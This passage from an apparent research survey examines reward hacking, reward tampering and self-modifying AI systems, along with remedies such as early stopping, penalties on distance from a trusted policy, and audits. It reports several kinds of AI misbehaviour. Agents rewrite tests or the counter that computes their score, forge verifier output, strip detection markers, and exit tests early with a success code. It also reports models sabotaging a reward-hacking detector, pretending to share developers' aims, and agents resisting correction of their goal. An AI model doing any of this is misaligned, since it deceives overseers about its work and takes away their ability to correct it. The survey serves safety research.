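A system can also write the questions. In R-Zero, a self-play system from 2025, one model writes questions and another, the solver, answers them. The majority answer serves as the label. According to He and colleagues, the question writer gets the most reward when the solver's confidence is close to 50%, and it loses reward for repeating itself.

Self-play theorem provers also favour problems of medium difficulty, but a proof checker decides whether each proof is valid. R-Zero uses the solver's own answers to judge how hard a question is, and it treats the majority answer as correct. This is a problem because the majority answer is least reliable on questions that divide the solver. Suppose an answer's share of the votes always matched its chance of being right, so that an answer with 90% of the votes was right 90% of the time. The majority answer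 would still be right only half of the time on the questions that earn the question writer the highest reward, because it gets only half of the votes on them.

Labels also may not become more accurate as the solver improves. Once the solver can answer a question reliably, the writer has to find a harder one to keep earning reward. The writer can also earn reward for a bad question. If a question about a train's arrival time leaves out the speed, the solver has to guess, and its answers may split in a way that earns the writer a reward.

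More training can nevertheless improve the labels. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) describes a system that starts with some labelled problems and then labels others itself. Its labels became more accurate over three rounds, even as it moved on to harder problems. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes a system that gives the question writer a few human-provided examples and also trains on some human-provided problems of medium difficulty. In both cases, people supply some of the information that a vote lacks.

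Absolute Zero (2025) gets its labels from running code. For example, the model writes a program, and the solver predicts what it will print for a given input. Running the program gives the correct answer, even if every attempt by the solver gave a different one. But the system can only learn from tasks that code can check. Correct labels also don't ensure that the tasks are useful, so the model could still write endless trivial programs, much as a theorem prover can produce endless trivial theorems.

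Newer systems have extended self-play to other kinds of task. *Dr. Zero* (2026) describes agents that learn to answer questions by searching for information. They need no human questions or answers, but they need an external search tool, so the system is not closed. *MM-Zero* (2026) applies self-play to models that work with images. After three rounds, an 8-billion-parameter model's average score on visual mathematics rose from 50.7% to 54.1%, and two further rounds brought more improvement. These scores show the solver improved, but they do not measure the accuracy of the labels it learned from.

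### A model as judge

Voting does not work for essays or websites, because two good ones may have nothing in common. The usual alternative is to have a model grade the work. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) traces this approach to methods such as Self-Refine (2023), in which one model writes, criticises and revises its own work. The paper also cites 2024 research finding that self-correction without outside feedback did not improve a model's reasoning and sometimes made it worse.

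Park and Choi tested an agent that repeatedly changes its work while a judge decides which changes to keep. Simulated users, whom the agent could not access, provided the real measure of success. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but in 56% of them the real result stayed the same or got worse. When the agent judged its own changes, it kept all of them, and later changes undid 19% of the best result it had reached.

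A stronger judge did not solve the problem, even though it could read the complete work, the latest changes and its own earlier verdicts. Of the changes it accepted, 44% made the result worse, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. On another task, where the work showed whether it met the specification, the same judge no longer mistook failures for progress. Park and Choi conclude that what a judge can observe matters more than how good it is.

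This is a small pilot by two independent researchers, who describe their draft as preliminary, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other agents and tasks. But the comparison between the two tasks is useful. A judge inside a closed system can only assess what is in it, and the strong judge failed when the evidence was outside.

Training can also teach an agent to please its judge, which the agent in this experiment was not learning to do. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports that a model trained to predict how software would respond could raise its scores by adding praise for its own predictions, without making them more accurate. The developers based part of the reward on fixed rules, which praise could not influence.

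### Retraining the judge

Developers often respond to such tricks by retraining the judge on the agent's latest outputs. If the judge has overrated an output, new comparisons should teach it to score that output lower. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) shows that retraining can fail because the agent's outputs also determine what the judge learns next.

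An update to the agent therefore has two effects. It changes the outputs that the current judge scores, and it changes the data for the next judge. Ordinary training takes only the first effect into account. Gauthier and colleagues derive a correction for the second. In a simplified version, the correction for an output y is

−(r(y) − u(y)) × s(y),

where r(y) is the judge's score and u(y) is the output's true worth. The sensitivity s(y) measures how easily retraining on y would change its score. (It is the squared length of the gradient of the score with respect to the judge's weights.)

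Suppose output A scores 9 but is worth only 3, output B scores 7 and is worth 7, and the sensitivity is 0.5 for both. Ordinary training rewards A more. The correction multiplies A's gap of 6 between score and worth by 0.5, which lowers its score by 3, from 9 to 6. B has no gap and stays at 7, so an agent that accounts for retraining prefers B.

In a simulation where the true worth of outputs was known, an agent without the correction first moved towards the best output and then drifted away, even though the judge kept learning from true scores of the agent's outputs. With the correction, the agent reached the best output. The agent was most likely to drift away when the judge was too simple to represent the true worth, and a larger judge often did much better without any correction.

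Gauthier and colleagues also trained a 1-billion-parameter language model. A second model stood in for human preferences, and a third compared the finished models' answers to 817 questions. Excluding ties, the model trained with the correction won 63% of comparisons against one trained without it. A version that estimated the judge's errors from changes in its scores, instead of consulting the stand-in for human preferences, won 55%. These results show that the correction helped, but not how often ordinary retraining leads to collapse.

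The version that estimates the errors looks better suited to a closed system, but it still needed the stand-in's preferences to retrain the judge. If a closed system used its own judge's preferences instead, retraining could repeat that judge's mistakes, and the changes in score would not reveal them.

### Many narrow games and a judge of games

Schaul proposes language games as a way to avoid relying on a single general judge. He defines a language game as a set of rules, expressible in code, under which one or more players read and write text and each receives a numerical score at the end. Proving a given theorem could be one game, and finding the bug in a program could be another. A reliable score is much easier to write for a narrow game than for everything the observer might care about.

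Something must still choose the games, and Schaul calls this part a meta-critic. Schaul gives several reasons why it can be less precise than an ordinary critic. It judges whole games instead of every output, and no game has to match the observer's goal perfectly, as long as playing it does more good than harm. The meta-critic can also wait until the agent has played a game for a while before judging it. Schaul thinks spotting bad behaviour afterwards may be much easier than designing a game that prevents it.

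A simple calculation supports him. Suppose that 60 of 100 games each improve the agent by one unit and the other 40 each make it worse by one unit. Playing all of them gives a net gain of 20 units. A meta-critic that judges 80% of each kind correctly would keep 48 good games and 8 bad ones, doubling the net gain to 40 units despite its 20 mistakes.

This assumes that the meta-critic's mistakes are unrelated to how the system finds games. Schaul also suggests that agents could eventually write their own games. If an agent earned a reward for each game that the meta-critic accepted, it would have an incentive to seek games that the meta-critic overrates. The meta-critic is also a proxy, because it cannot receive the observer's judgement. Schaul acknowledges part of this difficulty. He writes that when the agent both creates and chooses its games, the process lacks the clear feedback of the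 individual games, and that it is an open question whether measures such as learning progress would be enough.

Waiting for the results doesn't always help either. Majority voting fits Schaul's definition of a language game. On DAPO, a meta-critic that checked after 300 steps would have found accuracy rising and kept the game, but accuracy collapsed later. If the meta-critic had measured progress by the game's own score, voting would have looked most successful after the collapse. Testing on a reserved set of problems with true answers would have revealed the decline, and the sample of tasks that Schaul suggests for guiding exploration could serve the same purpose.

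### Training models to debate

Schaul lists debate as an existing example of a language game. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model to debate solutions to competition-style mathematics problems. The model plays both the solver and an opponent who argues that the solution is wrong. A weaker model judges the exchange eight times. If six of the eight verdicts favour the solver, the solver gets a reward of 0.75 and the opponent gets 0.25. The judge does not learn, and the researchers used the true answers only to measure the results.

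In a comparison run, the same model trained with the judge but without an opponent. Its reward kept rising, but its accuracy began to fall. About 30% of the way through training, roughly 90% of its solutions contained text written as if by the judge or an opponent. The judge's explanations eventually shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With an opponent, the judge's verdicts remained a much better guide to the truth, and accuracy stayed near its peak for longer. The peak itself was also slightly higher:

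| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between using the judge alone and using true answers. The lasting accuracy matters more than the two extra points, because without true answers there is no way to tell when to stop.

When the researchers weakened the judge, the opponent in the debates invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable and the solver more accurate, but the solver also began writing in capital letters and making accusations.

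In early trials of the game without a word limit, the opponent won almost every debate by writing long criticisms that swayed the judge. Kenton and colleagues then limited criticisms to 150 words. They think that, without such restrictions, debate training will by default teach players to exploit the judge. They also report that in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), reward hacking worsened even as the solver became more accurate. They note one key difference, which is that Wells's model had largely mastered its easier set of problems before training.

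In a closed system, nobody could add the word limit after seeing the first trials. The builders would have to get the rules right beforehand, or the meta-critic would have to detect that the opponent was winning by length. The experiments also covered only mathematics with definite answers. Kenton and colleagues warn that on more subjective questions, a judge may be much worse at telling a sound argument from a merely persuasive one.

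## Systems that can rewrite their own code or scoring

An agent that flatters its judge still needs the judge to produce a high score, but an agent that can edit the file holding the score does not. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, call such editing reward tampering, which means inappropriate influence on the process that produces the reward. They distinguish it from gaming a reward that still works as its builders wrote it.

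### Trivial theorems and an altered counter

Suppose that in Schaul's system a small program adds 1 to a counter whenever the verifier accepts a new proof. The agent could raise the number in several ways without doing anything useful:

| What the agent does | Kind of behaviour | State of the scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Proves that n + 1 > n, then that n + 2 > n, and so on | Exploiting the reward | The counter works correctly and counts worthless proofs |
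| Changes "add 1" to "add 1,000", or writes a bigger number into the counter | Tampering with the reward function | The program or its output has changed |
| Replaces the verifier's "rejected" with "accepted" before the counter reads it | Tampering with the reward's input | The program still works but receives false information |

An agent that exploits the count still has to prove something, so a filter for trivial statements would make the exploit harder. A better verifier would not help against an agent that writes a million into the counter, because that agent bypasses the verifier and doesn't have to prove anything.

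An action is tampering if it changes something the builders assumed the agent would leave alone. By that standard, the Countdown-Code models that rewrote their own test were tampering, because the test computed their reward. An agent that uses a bug in Lean's kernel is only exploiting a flaw, because it doesn't change the kernel's code.

The counter is inside the system, so closing the system does not protect it. Schaul's agent is unable to change the counter only because its permitted actions don't include editing it. Schaul argues that making a fixed part of an agent modifiable can only raise the limit on its performance, since the agent could always restore the old value. This is true of the limit, but training optimizes the reward, which can rise without better performance. If the counter becomes modifiable, the agent can get the highest reward without proving anything.

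### A machine that demands a proof

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) proposed a machine that may rewrite any of its own software, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful.

The machine starts with a program for solving problems and another that searches for proofs. It also holds axioms, which are formal assumptions about its hardware, its starting code, its surroundings and its utility function. The utility function gives the quantity that the machine tries to maximise, such as the total reward it expects over the rest of its life. The proof searcher looks for a new program together with a proof that

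expected utility of switching now > expected utility of carrying on.

When it finds such a pair, the machine runs the new program, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

If the machine keeps its current code, it may still find a better rewrite later. A proof that switching now is better than keeping the current code therefore also shows that switching is better than waiting for an alternative, and Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal. This assumes that the axioms are consistent, because contradictory axioms would make it possible to prove any rewrite useful. The machine must also skip every improvement it cannot prove useful, either because no proof exists or because it lacks the time to find one.

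One of Schmidhuber's examples is a machine that must prove or disprove Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Its reward is 1/t, where t is the time it takes. The machine is rewarded for settling the same conjecture the observer cares about, so a faster machine is also better for the observer.

Rewarding the number of proofs gives a different result. Suppose the observer wants a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and the present program would prove 40,000 theorems on average, with a 5% chance of proving the hypothesis. A rewrite that specialises in easy theorems would prove 50,000 on average, with a 1% chance of proving the hypothesis. If the machine can prove these figures, it will have a valid proof that the rewrite increases the expected count and will accept it, but the observer's chance of success will drop by four-fifths.

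Schmidhuber's machine can change its utility function if the new one is provably better according to the old one. Whether this requirement prevents tampering depends on what the old function measures. If it measures valid proofs, writing a million into the counter doesn't increase utility. But if it reads the counter, and the axioms allow the machine to write there, there is a short proof that writing a bigger number increases utility.

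In one of his sample axioms, Schmidhuber assumes that only input from outside can change the part of memory that determines the reward, which would prevent the machine from raising its reward by editing that memory itself. He also describes "uninteresting" environments in which the machine gets the most reward by endlessly repeating one pleasurable action. It may then delete most of its own software, including the proof searcher.

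### Which agents would change their own goal

In 2008 Stephen Omohundro argued that intelligent systems would tend to protect their goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if future versions of the system still pursue it. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) supports this with a proof that an agent will not change its utility function if it modifies itself only for a definite gain. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues show that the argument depends on how the agent evaluates the future. They compare three kinds of agent, which they call hedonistic, ignorant and realistic.

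Suppose utility is between 0 and 1 at each step, and each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. An agent that keeps proving theorems gets 0.3 per step, for a total of 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3. It could instead install a utility function that always returns 1. It would then have no reason to prove theorems, and we can suppose it would stop.

| Agent | How it evaluates the new function | Value of keeping the old one | Value of switching |
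|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have afterwards | 3 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By its present function, assuming that it will carry on proving theorems | 3 | 3 |
| Realistic | By its present function, expecting that it will stop | 3 | 0 |

The hedonistic agent switches to a different utility function. The ignorant agent sees no difference between switching and keeping its current one, so it may switch by accident and harm itself. Only the realistic agent has a reason to keep its utility function.

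Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent with an optimal first policy makes only harmless changes to itself. Choosing a successor is one of the agent's actions, so an optimal policy avoids any successor that would do worse by the original utility function in some situation that could arise. The same reasoning applies to each successor's own choice of successor. The agent may still rewrite its code, for example to run faster, as long as it acts equally well.

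Their example is an agent that plays chess by typing its moves. A bug in the program lets it type a command that sets its utility function to 1 forever. A hedonistic agent would use the command, but a realistic agent would not, because it would expect to win fewer games afterwards.

Everitt and colleagues point out in a footnote that the theorem covers changes to the utility function but not to the information the function receives. The realistic chess player might still alter the chessboard program so that it reports wins. Similarly, an agent whose utility is the number in the counter could protect that utility function and then change the number.

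### Protecting a mistaken goal

A realistic agent protects its utility function whether or not the function is right. In the earlier example, policy A proves 900 routine theorems and policy B proves eleven theorems, including the Riemann hypothesis. Suppose the builders realise that counting proofs was a mistake and try to install a utility function that rewards only a proof of the hypothesis. The agent judges this change by its current function, which counts proofs. It expects 900 points without the change and only 11 with it, so it has a reason to resist. It would also refuse to switch to "always 1", because its successor would prove fewer theorems.

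Everitt and colleagues accept that realistic agents would resist correction in this way. They describe a related problem with an agent whose utility function changes as it learns what people want. Its later versions would pursue something different, so the agent would prefer to modify itself to stop learning. It might also remove its tendency to explore if exploring lowers its expected utility.

Nobody can try to repair a system while it is fully closed. But Schaul expects that people who build very capable AI in practice will want to keep checking and adjusting it throughout training. An agent that protected its utility function would get in their way.

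These results describe perfect maximisers that know what each change to themselves would do. A language model trained by reinforcement learning does not calculate the expected utility of editing its own code, so the theorem does not predict what it will do. The theorem is more useful as a warning to designers, because even an ideal agent that never corrupts its own goal can be undesirable if that goal is wrong.

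### Remedies for tampering

The 2019 work on reward tampering tries to remove the incentive to tamper without making the agent resist correction. Its main example is a grid with a diamond and two rocks, which the agent can push into a goal area. The user wants only the diamond there, so the intended reward is +1 for the diamond and −1 for each rock. By mistake, the reward function initially favours rocks. The agent can get it corrected by visiting the user, but it can also stand on two special squares that switch the values of rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1.

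An ordinary agent that maximises its total reward will set both values to +1 and collect everything. With all three objects in the goal area, it receives 3, although the intended reward is 1 − 2 = −1. Everitt and colleagues compare this with several other designs:

| Design | What the agent does in the example |
|---|---|
| Maximises whatever reward it will receive | Sets both values to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
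| Plans by its present reward function and allows for later changes to it | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Plans by its present reward function and ignores later changes | Neither avoids the user nor touches the values, and collects diamonds |
| Treats the user's correction as evidence about the true goal | Visits the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |

The agent that plans for later changes to its reward function is the realistic agent described earlier, which will protect a mistaken reward function from correction. The agent that ignores later changes plans as though it will always have its present reward function. It therefore has no incentive to prevent a correction or to change the function itself, and it follows the new function after a correction. The disadvantage is that it also won't protect a good reward function from accidental damage.

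An agent that learns the goal from the user can plan for corrections before they arrive, but it needs a good model of how the user's behaviour relates to the goal. If that model is wrong, the agent may treat a valid correction as uninformative. It might also seek information by unacceptable means, such as interrogating the user. In a variation that avoids modelling the user's reasoning, the agent estimates which reward function it would have had under a fixed, safe policy, and then pursues that one. In the grid, a safe policy might be to go to the user and stay there.

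Tampering with the reward's input needs different remedies. In a second version of the grid, the agent can attach fake pictures of diamonds to its camera, and a reward based on the latest image counts them as real. One remedy is to base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead. An agent that has attached four pictures can still predict that the goal area is empty, so its belief about the number of diamonds stays the same. For the proof counter, this would mean rewarding the agent's belief that a valid proof exists, which a forged verifier message would not change.

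This works only if the reward function can read the agent's beliefs correctly. If it can't, the agent may be able to earn reward by adopting beliefs that the function misreads. Another remedy is to give the reward function the agent's whole history. In principle, it could then reward only the exact series of actions that does the job. But builders who knew that series could program it directly, without training an agent.

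The guarantees also depend on assumptions that may fail in practice, such as that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people can read the function, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate. Everitt and colleagues discuss isolating or encrypting the reward process, but they do not expect such barriers to hold against increasingly capable agents.

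Designs that learn from the user have a problem in a closed system, where no user can send corrections. The design that ignores later changes to its reward function could still work, but it would keep the first one permanently. None of the remedies improves that function. An agent with no incentive to tamper with the counter can still go on proving trivial theorems. Everitt and colleagues leave open the problem of choosing a good reward.

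### EURISKO and the rule that took the credit

Lenat encountered tampering decades before this theory. After AM, his program for exploring mathematics, he built EURISKO, which could also invent new heuristics, or rules of thumb, to guide its own search. In *EURISKO*, Lenat writes that each concept and rule had a list of properties, including a number called Worth and a record of who had created that concept or rule.

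The journalist George Johnson describes how the scores changed when EURISKO designed fleets for a war game. Energy guns started with a Worth of 500 out of a maximum of 1,000, but this fell to 100 as the program discovered that armour could easily stop them. At first every concept listed Lenat as its creator, but over time more and more listed one of the program's own rules.

One of those rules soon reached almost the maximum Worth, and Lenat could not at first see why. He found that the rule, which had discovered nothing itself, added its name to the list of discoverers whenever another part of the program made a valuable discovery. In terms of the later theory, the rule falsified the records that the scoring formula used, without changing the formula.

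Stopping a EURISKO rule from inflating its own score was awkward because the program's rules had access to its code, including any safeguard that Lenat might add. He eventually put a small amount of code where the rest of the program could not change it. EURISKO had gained little from being able to change code at that level. Lenat had represented its main control loop as data so that the program could improve it, but he reports that its attempts "always resulted in bugs".

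### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Language models have become much better at programming, which has made self-modifying systems practical. Schmidhuber's design required a proof that a change would help. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that such a proof is impossible in practice for most changes to an AI system, so their system makes a change and measures the result instead.

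It starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and a small program that lets the model run commands and edit files. The language model stays fixed, while the program around it can change. Each round has four steps:

- The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
- The parent reads the records of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
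- It adds that feature to a copy of its own code.
- The system tests the new agent on programming tasks and keeps it if it still works and can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The useful changes included better editing tools and ways to handle long inputs. The full system did better than both a version without the archive and a version in which the original agent made all the changes. These results are good evidence that self-modification helped with the programming tasks.

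The method assumes that an agent that scores higher on programming tasks is also better at improving itself. That is plausible, since both involve writing code, but it makes the benchmark a proxy for both programming skill and the ability to self-improve. Selection also favours any agent with a high score, however it got that score. If two agents have the same number of offspring but one scores twice as high because it cheats, the system will pick the cheating agent as a parent roughly twice as often.

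In a separate experiment, the researchers tried to use the same method to stop agents from inventing test results. Some agents had written text that looked like the output of a testing tool they had never run. To detect this, the researchers used markers that showed when an agent had used a tool. One agent was told to leave the markers alone but removed them, and so scored highly without solving the problem of invented results.

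Zhang and colleagues had prevented the agents from changing the archive or the choice of parents, much as Lenat had protected part of EURISKO. But the agents could still edit the code that produced the markers the check depended on. Protecting the scoring program is not enough if the agent controls the records that program reads. The researchers caught the trick because they could trace each change and read the code.

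Later systems can modify more of the process. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while it works, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how well all of an agent's descendants perform. Judging an agent by its descendants makes sense if the aim is to find agents that are good at producing better agents. But if one descendant gets a false high score by defeating the check, that score could make all its ancestors look better too.

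*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, a system that can also edit the procedure by which it modifies itself, and says this system improved performance in several fields. Such gains are hard to interpret if the agents can change the scoring. A small change can be enough to make a check pass, as when an agent in the 2026 formalisation project added `sorry` to the list of permitted axioms.

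Agents can also put a lot of effort into their scoring when nobody has invited them to rewrite themselves. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents that attacked an outside company during a test seemed to do so mainly to understand how their scorer worked.

### From small cheats to tampering

Training on an exploitable reward can also make an agent more likely to tamper with its reward directly. Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, tested this in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024) by training language models on a series of artificial tasks, each with a way to cheat. In the first, a model could earn reward by agreeing with a user's political views. In a later one, it could change a checklist to hide unfinished work. The researchers then gave the models access to the code that computed their reward, which the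 models had not had during training.

A model trained on the whole series changed its reward in 45 of 32,768 attempts, or about 0.14%. In seven of those, it also altered tests in a way that hid the change. A model without this training never tampered in 100,000 attempts. Training models to stop the earlier kinds of cheating reduced tampering but did not eliminate it. The rate was low and the tasks were artificial, so the experiment mainly showed that cheating can spread from the earlier tasks to reward tampering.

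A later study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), found much higher rates of misbehaviour with more realistic training. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues first gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, such as ending the testing program early with the code that signals success. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training that they knew were open to such tricks.

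The model learned to cheat, and around the same time it began to misbehave in ways that training had never rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. In half of its responses to simple questions about its goals, its reasoning involved pretending to share its developers' aims. Ordinary safety training on conversations made the model behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted as an agent.

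These rates show what can follow once a model has learned to use such tricks. The researchers had described the tricks in advance, so the rates do not measure how often models discover them by themselves.

Changing one line of the model's instructions to say that cheating was acceptable during training reduced its wider misbehaviour by 75–90%, although it still cheated in more than 99% of cases. This was probably because the model no longer learned to connect cheating with breaking rules or deceiving people. Preventing the cheating also reduced the wider misbehaviour.

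Such an instruction might make an agent less likely to sabotage other work, but it would not make the rewarded outputs any better.

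## What outside checks can repair, and what they cost

Builders cannot tell from the training record which accepted outputs are wrong. They can either limit how far training goes, so that a flawed reward does less damage, or add new information about the true goal. Limits take less work because nobody has to examine the outputs. But they hold back good changes along with bad ones, and they usually rely on an estimate of how closely the proxy follows the goal.

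### Stopping early

The simplest limit is to stop training before the true reward starts to fall. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, work out when to stop. They tested thousands of combinations of small simulated environments and rewards. In 19.3% of cases, the true reward rose and then fell as they optimised the proxy harder.

Their stopping rule treats each reward function as an arrow in the space of visit counts, which record how often a policy takes each action in each situation. The angle between two arrows measures how much the rewards differ, and at 0° both rewards rank all policies in the same order. Training first moves in the direction of the proxy's arrow. When it reaches the edge of what any policy can achieve, it turns to follow the edge, at an angle φ to the arrow. Each further turn increases φ.

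Suppose the builders know that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. The true reward's arrow could then be as far as φ + θ from the direction of travel. Once that sum passes 90°, more training could lower the true reward. The proxy's gain per unit of distance is its steepest possible gain times cos φ, so the builders should stop when

gain in proxy per unit of distance < sin θ × steepest possible gain.

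If θ is 30°, they should stop when the proxy is rising at less than half of its steepest rate.

In the experiments, this rule prevented every fall in the true reward, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule is pessimistic because it stops as soon as any reward within the angle could fall, even though most would have kept rising. If the builders underestimate the angle, the result can be as bad as with no rule.

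For Schaul's proof count, the rule would end training almost at once. Suppose C contains 5,000 routine theorems and the Riemann hypothesis. The proxy's arrow has 5,001 equal entries, while the observer's has a single non-zero entry. The angle between them has a cosine of 1/√5,001, so it is about 89.2°. This ignores limits on which combinations of theorems an agent can prove. The builders would have to stop as soon as the proxy's gain fell below 99.99% of its steepest rate.

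### Staying close to a trusted policy

Builders can also let training continue but penalise the agent for moving away from a reference policy they trust, such as its own policy before training. *Correlated Proxies* measures how far the agent has moved by comparing how often each policy visits each situation. A more common penalty compares only the policies' actions, so it may be very small for one unusual early step, even if that step leads to situations the reference policy never reaches.

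As Liu and colleagues write it, training maximises

average proxy reward − λ√χ², with λ = σ√(1 − r²).

Here r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the reference policy, and σ is the proxy's standard deviation under the same policy. For each situation and action, χ² uses the ratio of the new policy's visits to the reference policy's visits. It is the average squared difference between that ratio and 1, weighted by the reference policy's visits.

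The correlation provides a guarantee. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the reference policy. On that scale, the true reward equals r times the proxy plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy. If the new policy raises the proxy by m, the first part contributes r × m. The remainder may move either way, but it can fall by at most √(χ² − m²). The true reward therefore changes by at least

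r × m − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − m²).

With r = 0.8, m = 1 and χ² = 2, the bound is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so the true reward must have improved. With the same gain in the proxy but χ² = 5, the bound is 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4, and the true reward may have fallen.

*Correlated Proxies* reports that penalties on visits led to higher true rewards in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood glucose regulation, and in training a language model. Penalties on actions alone were hard to tune in some environments, where they either failed to prevent reward hacking or left little room for improvement.

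The penalty is hardest to overcome when the observer wants something the reference policy almost never does. Suppose the reference policy proves the Riemann hypothesis once in a million runs and a new policy proves it half the time. Then √χ² is about 500. With r = 0.8, the new policy would have to raise the proxy by 300 standard deviations to offset the penalty. If the reference policy never proves the hypothesis, r is undefined and the guarantee doesn't apply.

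Liu and colleagues take the same idea further by training the agent to do as well as possible under the worst true reward that has correlation r with the proxy, which means maximising the lower bound above. Their penalty is much stronger than the earlier one when the proxy is poor. If σ = 1, its weight relative to the proxy rises from 0.75 at r = 0.8 to about 10 at r = 0.1, while the weight of the earlier penalty rises from 0.6 to about 1.

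In five simulated environments, their agents had better worst-case results than agents trained with the earlier penalty. But the builders still have to choose r. If they set it too high, the guarantee fails, and if they set it too low, the agent gives up improvements it could safely have made. To estimate r, someone has to measure the true reward on a sample of the reference policy's behaviour before the system is closed.

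Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, avoids estimating r by lowering the reward wherever several models or human raters disagree. In simulations with artificial raters, this reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6%. The method assumes that the reward can be badly wrong only where the models or raters disagree. A bug in a proof checker breaks that assumption, because the checker gives the same wrong verdict every time.

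### When a KL penalty fails

Developers of language models usually measure the distance from the reference policy by KL divergence and subtract β × KL from the reward, where β sets the strength of the penalty. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), which Moya and colleagues cite, argues that this penalty does not protect against heavy-tailed reward errors, meaning errors whose probability falls more slowly than exponentially as their size grows.

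A short calculation shows why. Suppose the reference policy produces an output with probability p, and a critic overrates that output by S points. To gain one point on average from this mistake, the agent has to produce the output with probability 1/S. When p is much smaller than 1/S, the KL cost is roughly

(1/S) × [ln(1/(pS)) − 1].

If p shrinks like 1/S³, the logarithm grows far more slowly than S, so the cost approaches zero for ever larger errors. If p shrinks like e^(−S), the cost approaches 1 instead:

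| Size of the error, S | KL cost if p = 1/S³ | KL cost if p = e^(−S) | √χ² if p = 1/S³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.94 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 1.00 | 100 |

In the heavy-tailed case, an agent can gain unlimited points from the critic's mistakes with almost no KL divergence and without improving its work. The last column gives some support to the χ² penalty, which increases as the error grows.

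A verifier that gives only 0 or 1 cannot make huge errors, so a KL penalty works better with such a verifier. Moya and colleagues show that if training starts at the reference policy and always improves the penalised reward, the KL divergence stays below (1 − p)/β, where p is now the share of outputs accepted at the start. The probability of any group of outputs can then change by at most √(KL/2). In the digit task, where copying a wrong hint earned the full reward, the verifier accepted 69.5% of answers before reinforcement learning. With β = 10, no group's probability could have changed by more than about 12 percentage points. This limit would have kept accepted errors from rising above 51%, from 39% at the start, but it would also have kept correct answers from rising above 43%.

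### Adding audits

Unlike these limits, an audit checks whether an accepted output is correct. Moya and colleagues use the results to change the direction of training. Let g be the change in the model's weights that raises acceptance fastest, and h the change that raises the probability of the audited errors fastest. Ordinary training moves the weights along g. The simplest correction would subtract a multiple of h from g, but this can also make correct outputs rarer, because they depend on the same weights as wrong ones.

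Their projected audit correction first removes the part of h that lies along g:

h⊥ = h − (g · h / |g|²) g.

Training then moves along g − λh⊥, where λ sets the strength of the correction. Acceptance grows at the rate g · (g − λh⊥), which equals |g|², the same as without the correction, because h⊥ is perpendicular to g. Accepted outputs are either correct or errors, so any reduction in the growth of accepted errors is matched by an equal increase in the growth of correct outputs.

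In a model with two weights, suppose that g = (1, 0), h = (0.6, 0.5) and λ = 3, and that the audits cover every error. The projection leaves h⊥ = (0, 0.5), and the rates of change are:

| Update | Acceptance | Accepted errors | Correct outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | +1.00 | +0.60 | +0.40 |
| Subtract 3h | −0.80 | −1.23 | +0.43 |
| Subtract 3h⊥ | +1.00 | −0.15 | +1.15 |

The unprojected correction removes errors faster, but most of that comes from having fewer outputs accepted. The projected one turns errors into correct outputs.

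Moya and colleagues prove that accepted errors become rarer and correct outputs more common whenever λ|h⊥|² is greater than h · g, which is the rate at which ordinary training would increase errors. They also bound the hacked share over time. Let k be the strength of the correction and D the greatest pressure towards errors from the reward. The hacked share q(t) is then at most

q(0)e^(−kt) + (D/4k)(1 − e^(−kt)).

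If q starts at 0.5, with D = 0.4 and k = 1, the bound falls towards 0.1. Doubling the correction strength halves that limit to 0.05.

The theorem's main assumption is coverage, which means that the audited set includes every accepted error the agent has any chance of producing during training. This is a demanding condition for an agent that writes new proofs, because nobody can list its future mistakes. Moya and colleagues show that partial coverage can be enough if the changes that suppress the audited errors also suppress the others. But in an artificial problem with a small neural network, auditing only a small fixed set left many errors at the end.

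Random audits do not require a fixed set. If each accepted output has a one-in-four chance of being audited, counting each error found as four gives the right h on average. The estimate becomes noisier as audits become rarer, so a single update may go in the wrong direction.

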